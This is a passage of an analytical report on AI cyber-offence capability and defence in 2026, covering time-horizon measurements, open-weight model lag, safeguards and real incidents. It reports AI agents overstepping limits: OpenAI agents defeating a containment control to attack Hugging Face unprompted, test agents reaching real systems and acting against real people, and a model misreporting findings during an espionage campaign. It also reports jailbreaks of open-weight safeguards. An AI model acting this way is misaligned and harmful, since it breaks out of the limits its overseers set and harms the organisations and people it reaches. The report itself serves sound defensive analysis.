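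Preparation can also include deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone. Cutting off a machine makes sense when

(chance the alarm is real) × (loss prevented) > (cost of the interruption).

If a breach would cost $5 million and isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, isolating it is worthwhile even if only one such alarm in 25,000 is real. Taking a payment system offline at a cost of $500,000 requires a 10% chance that the alarm is real. These figures are invented too, and they assume that acting would prevent the whole loss. Chismon's own framework supports this distinction, because its criteria for automated actions include their reach and how easily someone can reverse them. His insistence on a human decision is therefore convincing for the payment system but much less so for the laptop. Allowing an agent to isolate laptops overnight without human approval would remove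 much of an attacker's speed advantage.

Triage carries even less risk, because an agent that only reads logs can't break anything. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested how well eight models could reconstruct attacks from security records. The models found between 46% and 96% of the steps and never reported one that hadn't happened. In one five-minute stretch with 11 steps, the two best models listed all 11, while the GPT models listed between two and five. But the records contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise on an ordinary day.

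Restrictions on the use of AI models can also hinder defenders. According to Dawson and Wood, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on commercial models at first blocked Hugging Face's responders from using those models to analyse the attack. AI companies can reduce this problem by approving defenders for wider access, but those who apply only after an intrusion has begun may be approved too late.

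SANS quotes a more optimistic argument from Royal Hansen of Google, who says there are "far more defenders in the world than there are attackers" and that defenders need the same automation. Having more defenders helps when they share tools and warnings, but it helps less during an intrusion, when each company can rely only on its own staff and perhaps a hired monitoring firm.

In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the American think tank CSIS also expects AI to transform defence eventually. It warns of "severe vulnerability" until organisations have put the new systems in place, and notes that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings. The NCSC is building its own AI defence, Cyber Shield, for government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Martin, Chismon nevertheless tells organisations not to wait for such systems and to keep improving their security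 "the traditional way". This is probably the right advice even for a company that plans to buy an AI defender, given how much the passwords and network separation mattered in the June study.

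## How fast the capability grows and reaches attackers

The time organisations have to improve their security depends on how fast the best models improve at hacking and how long attackers must wait for models that good. Evaluators have estimated both in months, but their estimates depend heavily on what they tested and how much computing power they allowed.

### How a time horizon is measured

AISI tracks growth with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its test suite contains self-contained hacking tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Each model attempts every task, and AISI fits a curve relating its success rate to task length.

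The usual choice is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* that makes P equal to 0.8. If *b* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has only a one-hour horizon at 80%.

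With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a software economics paper that uses METR's version of the measure, warns that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

### Estimates of the doubling time

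AISI's horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they were doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, calls this figure an upper bound, so growth may have been faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, at 80% reliability and with 2.5 million tokens per task.

If the doubling time is *D* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) each year, which is about 2.8 at the eight-month rate and 5.9 at the 4.7-month rate. After two years, a one-hour horizon would become eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

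The estimated doubling time fell from 8 to 4.7 months partly because the two estimates cover different periods. The Trends Report covers models from early 2023, while the later estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason step by step. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research independently found the same pattern in offensive cyber tasks, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results for software engineering, a broader but related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. These three estimates of recent growth, each based on a separate set of tasks, are fairly close.

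In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than even AISI's 4.7-month rate predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

The suite could hardly settle the matter because it had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. These results can't distinguish a model with a 15-hour horizon from one with a 50-hour horizon. METR's measure has a similar ceiling, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR in excluding models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from the trend.

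### How the computing budget changes the answer

Limiting models to 2.5 million tokens made them comparable over time but left much of their capability unmeasured. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of progress.

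An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. A hobbyist with $1,000, the OC1 class, could pay for about a hundred average runs. The horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

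Extra tokens help because an agent can test an exploit, see that it failed and try something else. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine a long horizon. For example, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

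The token budget also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the year before AISI's analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month doubling time held at the smaller budget over that year, the doubling time at the larger budget was about 2.9 months, and the horizon grew about seventeenfold in a year. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a doubling time needs a stated budget. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets.

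### Why a longer horizon doesn't date the failure of a control

AISI's 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Extrapolating beyond the data is more uncertain, because past growth may not continue and the suite has no tasks longer than 12 hours.

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon wouldn't predict when AI will defeat standard defences, because nobody has established what horizon an agent needs to beat a given control. A hardware login key, for example, has no task length to compare with the horizon. If an agent can't produce the key's response and finds no other way in, a longer horizon may not help. But a single weakness in the login system could let in a model with a short horizon.

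Average scores can also rise while some skills don't improve. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Avoiding detection may be one such skill, since GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor in Irregular's tests.

AISI acknowledges that its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The horizon is still useful as a warning that test results go out of date quickly. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a company that relies on a year-old assessment of AI attackers is assuming a horizon about a sixth of the current one.

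### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers may not have access to the best models. Most of those are closed, so people can use them only through services their developers control. An attacker who wants to avoid that control can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copy.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On AISI's ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months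 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. But crossing a network is closer to a real attack than solving a single puzzle, so the longer lag may be more relevant. The difference between the two lags can be large. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking.

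In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months in cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber ability and bases the estimate on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the leading closed models but doesn't express the gap in months. The scores suggest why a single number would be hard to choose:

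- K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. In AISI's earlier tests Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which suggests a lag of about five months.
- K3 finished that range in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, which suggests a lag of about three months.
- On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. By this measure it had yet to catch up with them at all.

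The length of the lag also depends on the date it is counted from. AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead describe the best open-weight model "today" as level with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. Their newsletter is dated 23 October, so 6 to 7 months earlier is late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lag counted this way grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out, so it will usually be longer than AISI's.

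The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different models, tests and starting dates, and most fall between four and seven months. Evaluators disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's average lag for general ability since January 2026 is four months, shorter than its lag for cyber. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall.

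AISI warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seems to have come close within about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result that supports them. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. An OC2 group with $10,000 could pay for about ten such exploits.

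Low prices also make up for some of the lag. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore afford more attempts, although complete privacy requires paying for hardware that can run a very large model.

### Removing cyberattack material from training

Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

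The cuts had a small effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, while the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3, released just over three months earlier, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept most of the improvement over K3. This is probably because much of the skill needed to exploit software is ordinary programming skill.

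The reduction amounts to a delay of roughly two to four weeks. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points in 99 days, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points. If progress was steady, gaining 9.5 points would take just over two weeks. Percentage points understate changes near 100%, so it is arguably better to compare the log odds of success, which gives a little under four weeks. An attacker could avoid even this delay by choosing another model, such as DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the same tasks by Moonshot's count.

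Attackers might also be able to restore what Moonshot removed by training the downloaded model further. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training might undo the effect. There is no obvious reason to expect hacking ability to be harder to restore, though it could be.

Government rules might cause a longer delay. In October China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the final rules also covered general-purpose models, they could stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their best models.

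### What safeguards and restricted access add

Developers of closed models can refuse requests, monitor accounts, ban customers, or give the most capable versions only to organisations they trust. Attackers will use whichever comes first, a way around these safeguards or an equally capable open-weight model. If the open-weight model arrives in five months, safeguards that hold for two months delay attackers by two months, while safeguards that hold for a year delay them by only five. Even perfect safeguards therefore can't delay attackers for longer than open-weight models take to catch up.

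Safeguards have improved a lot. AISI's Trends Report compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's, the difference between an hour's work and a working week. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method that worked against the best-defended ones. A working week is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but a much smaller one for an OC2 group with several weeks to spend. A developer may also notice the attempts and close the account, so it is hard to say how many months safeguards delay attackers.

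Open-weight models have much weaker protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work. However, anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

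Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, rather than trying to make a public model safe. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's account suggests that the head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that open-weight progress undermined this approach. "Moot" seems too strong, since five months is long enough to fix a lot of software.

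Restrictions also keep out some defenders. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that the people who draw up such lists can't anticipate who will be attacked next. A small hospital is unlikely to be on the list, so it benefits from the head start mainly through fixes that other organisations make.

### A dated example

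Suppose an agent needs an 80% time horizon of 40 hours, a working week for an expert, to cross a typical well-run network. The 40-hour figure is invented, because no one knows the real one. The example starts from AISI's rough estimate of 14 hours for the best models at 50 million tokens, dated to April 2026 because the newest models in that analysis came out then. It also assumes steady growth, a budget large enough for the longer tasks, and an open-weight lag of four to seven months.

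Going from 14 hours to 40 takes log₂(40/14), or about 1.5 doublings. The number of months from April 2026 until an open-weight model reaches the target is therefore

1.5 × (doubling time) + (open-weight lag).

| Doubling time | Best closed model | Open-weight, 4-month lag | Open-weight, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | April 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4.7 months | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
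| 2.9 months | August 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 |

The column for closed models also gives the date for an attacker who can get around their safeguards immediately. The 2.9-month rate best matches the 50-million-token starting point, while AISI measured the 4.7-month rate at the smaller budget. The choice of growth rate moves the date by almost eight months, and the choice of lag moves it by three. The 40-hour target is invented, and if an agent needed 80 hours instead, every date would be one doubling time later.

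The hardened Zero Energy network allows a rough check that doesn't use time horizons. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" on 1 September 2026, beat the network in every run it completed. A lag of four to seven months from that date would mean an equally capable open-weight model arrives between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects such models during 2027, which is compatible with this estimate but less precise.

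## What attacks on real organisations show

In the autumn of 2026, attackers used much cheaper models to break into companies, banks and government agencies around the world, without waiting for an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Unlike cyber ranges, these organisations had real staff, users and neglected machines. But a break-in is evidence about standard defences only if investigators can establish what the AI did, what people did, and whether the attack defeated a working control or got in where one was missing. Public accounts rarely cover all of this.

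### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Two months earlier it had noticed a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The group broke into a few of its targets.

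Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It explored networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected login details and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

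Many security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would have let other defenders check its account. Only Anthropic had the logs behind the 80–90% figure. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so some critics thought Claude had added little to the automation attackers already had. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

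These objections weaken the percentage more than the account of the campaign. Anthropic stood to gain from urging defenders to use AI, which it sells, but it also admitted that its product had helped spies and made mistakes in the process. The percentage, as a share of "the work", means little if a handful of human decisions determined whether an attack succeeded. In any case, the campaign is weak evidence about standard defences, because Anthropic didn't describe the victims' controls, and state-sponsored groups (RAND's class OC4) could already get past good ones without AI.

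### Attack software that anyone can download

Attacks did not rise as soon as many people expected. On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but that attacks had not risen to match. Two months later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" since September.

New software seems to explain the change better than new models do. An agentic offensive framework connects an AI model to hacking tools, so a user can state a goal in ordinary words and leave agents to pursue it. Developers made these frameworks for security teams that test defences with the owner's permission. The best known, ARTEX, came out in the summer of 2026. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert, dates attackers' use of ARTEX to August.

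Li Puhua, the Chinese security engineer who developed ARTEX, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies and a commercial version remain available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers run some of these panels, so the total doesn't show how many attackers there are, but removing the original didn't stop the tool from spreading.

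Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled, according to the FBI. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they are cheap and capable enough, and have few visible safeguards against use in attacks. The autumn's attacks therefore mostly show what a cheap model can do with good tools, and are poor evidence of what criminals could do with a model like Astra.

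The NCSC set out its findings on attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post co-written by Dave Chismon. Martin reports that the agents used ordinary tools on familiar weaknesses, and that best practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, and could learn instantly from a failed attempt. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused outages, while others left a foothold for agents or people to use later.

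America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came to much the same view a week later. Its alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA found that the frameworks changed neither the attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they targeted. The two agencies deal with different victims, so their agreement adds some support for this view, though CISA's alert cites the NCSC's post and isn't fully independent of it.

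This also helps explain what happened in September. Many of the record number of patches fixed newly found flaws, but the attacks that followed mostly used old weaknesses, so the surge in patches was not a good guide to when attacks would rise.

The FBI says ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, but some of its intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. A company that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop them. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen login details and isolating machines, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. This is more automation than Chismon supports, who wants a person to weigh each defensive action first.

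### A hundred companies for about $5,000

One campaign comes unusually close to the test proposed earlier, in which attackers with OC2 means succeed more than once in twenty attempts against well-run organisations. On 25 September 2026 a hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker had nothing more to do after launching the agents. The AI, which combined DeepSeek models and Claude Code, cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per successful break-in.

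The campaign's budget and timescale both fit OC2, and its success rate was about one in twelve. That rate is approximate because the reports count attacks by website but breaches by company. The campaign passes the test on these measures, but the reports omit whether the victims had working controls and staff on watch.

That omission could change the conclusion completely. Let *w* be the share of targets with a serious gap in their defences, *a* the agents' success rate against those targets, and *b* their success rate against everyone else. Then

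overall success rate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

If the agents got into 80% of the targets that had a gap, *b* depends on how many targets had one. If 10% did, those targets account for nearly every break-in, and *b* is only about 0.4%. If 2% did, *b* is about 7%, above the one-in-twenty threshold. The hundred break-ins are therefore compatible with standard defences either working almost perfectly or failing the test.

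A company as large as Deere presumably has security staff and most of the standard controls, but it also has more places to make a mistake. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals and old services. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company has 1,000 internet-facing systems, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious lapse. The chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A human attacker with time to check 20 systems at random would find a lapse about 2% of the time, whereas an agent that checks all 1,000 would find any lapse there is.

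The difference grows when an attacker needs several lapses. The FBI says these attacks work that way, by linking small misconfigurations until the attacker has administrator rights. If an attacker needs one lapse in each of three layers like the one above, the thorough agent finds a complete route about 25% of the time, while the human sampling at random finds one less than once in 100,000 tries. Skilled people don't search at random, so the real difference is smaller, but thoroughness may still be the most important thing AI has added to attacks so far.

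It also makes a control that fails harder to distinguish from one that is missing. Strictly, each lapse is a missing control. But almost no organisation applies its controls without exception, and official guidance has still been useful because human attackers overlooked most of the exceptions. A defence that holds only when it has no exceptions is much weaker against an agent that checks everything. The NCSC similarly warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

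Persistence has the same effect, because when each attempt is nearly free, attackers need only a tiny fraction to succeed. In October, the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, described an AI agent attacking the platform's systems non-stop for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users, and some users lost as much as $1,700.

### The European Commission and India's payment systems

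On 22 October, the European Commission, the EU's executive, first detected signs of a cyberattack. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesman who called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. The news site POLITICO had reported that the EU's security team identified the tool as ARTEX. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported an attack that used an AI tool.

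The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. Detection and containment therefore seem to have worked at least partly, despite the long disruption. But the Commission hasn't made public how the attackers got in or how much they directed the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the attackers defeated a working control to get in. The attack was the Commission's third disclosed incident of 2026, and Martin's account of the other two mentions no AI tool.

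India's case is more worrying for defenders who rely on spotting noisy attacks. CERT-In, India's national computer security incident team, warned in November of AI-assisted attacks on financial companies and on firms that process payments for government bodies and suppliers. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes in general terms how the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements, then let the normal payment process send the money without setting off an alert.

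Some of the controls were probably missing. India's cybercrime centre said the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers, and CERT-In pointed to gaps in how organisations check changes to their records. But the organisations presumably monitored their payment systems, and that monitoring didn't detect payments that looked legitimate. The intruders succeeded by acting like employees, which standard monitoring is bad at detecting whether or not AI is involved.

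CERT-In says AI mainly makes attacks faster. In one campaign, AI cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. The published account doesn't establish whether an agent or a person worked out which records to change. Knowing this would show how well AI understands an unfamiliar business. The FBI has since recommended that a person approve payments, but this will help only if the approver checks them against records the attacker could not have altered.

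### Attacks that may have beaten working controls

The attacks generally relied on old weaknesses and missing controls, but there may be exceptions. The FBI alert, ThreatRoundup and Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) describe several other campaigns that used the new frameworks.

| Target | Framework | Reported by | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
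| South Korean financial institutions | ARTEX | FBI | Attackers copied data on about 67,000 people |
| Customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service | ARTEX | FBI, Microsoft | Attempted logins at more than 2,250 customers |
| More than 200 organisations, in October | ARTEX | CrowdStrike | Campaign linked to a group called Vapor Panda |
| American aerospace companies | Cairn | Google | Intrusions; no number given |
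| Several universities in Asia | Cairn | Amazon | Breaches; attackers allegedly found a zero-day |

If Amazon's report about the universities is right, it is the clearest case of AI helping real attackers past a working control. It would not contradict the NCSC, which was describing the incidents it had seen itself. However, Greig calls the discovery alleged and gives no details of the universities' other controls.

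ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers, so the attack on its customers is a small version of the scenario that worried Rahul Madduluri, in which agents compromise a few widely used providers. However, the FBI's figure is for attempted logins and doesn't include how many succeeded. Microsoft attributes the attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, who could probably have done something similar without AI.

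In another campaign that Amazon found, several groups used ARTEX to steal the access keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then used those keys to run agents that looked for more keys. This weakens Rob T. Lee's argument that the expense of computing would limit swarms of agents, because the victims pay the bill until they or the AI provider notice and cancel the keys.

### When agents left their tests

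Accidents at AI companies are in one way better evidence than crimes, because the company has records of what its model did and what people told it to do. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin says that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. CERT-In has also disclosed that agents under evaluation gained unauthorised access to Indian systems.

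The basic entry routes show that these organisations had gaps, but they don't show the limit of the models' abilities. An agent that finds a working password has no reason to spend hours looking for a zero-day, and neither does a criminal. Attackers have rarely needed anything better than old weaknesses, so the fact that they mostly use these doesn't show that well-run organisations would be safe from them.

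The Hugging Face incident in July was more sophisticated because OpenAI's agents had to defeat a control meant to contain them before they could attack the company. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face discovered the attack and, after a closed model refused to help, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in fighting it off. Forlini notes that supporters of open models cite this as evidence that such models help defenders more than attackers. One case is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show a real organisation using AI to respond to an AI attack. No published range test had combined that with ordinary business systems and human staff.

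An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more here than the damage, because the government went about three months without knowing of an AI intrusion into one of its own services, even though the agent belonged to a company rather than to criminals or foreign spies.

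The UK's AI Security Institute had an accident too, when agents in one of its tests took action against real people. A summary by ICAEW, a British accountancy body, lists the failure to restrict the agents' access to the open internet among the mistakes, so a control was missing even at an organisation that specialises in the danger. Human review and good security practice limited the damage, and according to the institute's account, human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are very capable. That is plausible for an accident that happens while researchers are watching, but vigilance is a less reassuring defence against an attack in the middle of the night, when fewer people are likely to be watching.

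### Cathedral and Anthropic

Few public cases involve a victim with a serious security programme, and one of those few is disputed. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

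Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

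The two accounts differ mainly on how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral had permission for it. In both, AI agents got into the systems of a company that takes security seriously, which makes the case more relevant to standard defences than a break-in at a firm with an unpatched server. The entry through a supplier's software also fits the pattern at ConnectWise. The agents did not reach Anthropic's most valuable files, which may be because its internal barriers held or because Cathedral never tried to get past them.

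Neither side's account shows how much the agents did alone. Cathedral's researchers chose the target and ran the agents. They had a commercial reason to present the result as impressive, and Anthropic had an equally clear reason to present it as small. We also don't know how many attempts were made to get this one success. If Cathedral had tried and failed to do the same at thirty other companies, its success rate would be one in thirty-one, below the one-in-twenty threshold. Companies that sell security research tend to publicise their successes, so any failures would probably never become public.

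### What the public record leaves out

No agency has published a full count of AI-assisted break-ins. CISA declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI gave no number in December and named no victims or attackers. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, a precise but very small count. A long list of American agencies, including the Treasury, the Justice Department and the CIA, disclosed breaches in the autumn, but the list doesn't show which breaches involved AI.

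Companies that help victims after a break-in gave Reuters a rough measure of growth, saying they had seen 30–100% more breaches over a month than in the previous year. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli response company, reached its limit on 29 October. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) adds that people in the industry call the period "Black October", and that even ransomware gangs had more work than they could handle. If so, breaking in may no longer be the slowest part of the gangs' work.

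With that increase, a company that used to handle 100 breaches would now handle 130 to 200. If AI caused all of the increase, it would be responsible for 23% to 50% of the company's current cases. The share of attackers who used AI could be higher, because some of them would have succeeded without it. But other things may have contributed to the increase, and the response companies that spoke to Reuters may have been the busiest ones. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that some others disagreed that the industry was struggling to keep up.

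It is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Investigators can look for a framework's characteristic traces or for activity too fast for a person, but ordinary automated software is fast too. Only the AI provider sees what an attacker asked a closed model to do, and when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, often nobody else sees the requests. An attacker who used AI only to write an exploit beforehand may leave no sign of AI use on the victim's network.

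People can also attribute incidents to AI without evidence. Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks suffered outages in mid-November, around the time of the FBI's first ARTEX alert, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that nobody has found evidence of a link. The attack on the European Commission came to light the day after PHP's emergency patch for PHP2Shell, but this timing is equally weak evidence of a connection.

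Those who report attacks have an interest in how they are described. A victim may prefer to blame advanced AI than to admit to an old password. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Agencies such as the NCSC and CISA want organisations to follow their advice, so it suits them to conclude that the advice would have worked. These interests don't make the accounts false, and the agencies' case rests on many incidents. But "could have prevented" is a judgement about what would have happened, and outsiders can't check it without details of the victims' controls. The Commission confirmed the attack on it only after four weeks, once journalists had reported it. Its spokesman said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but outsiders still lack the details they would need.

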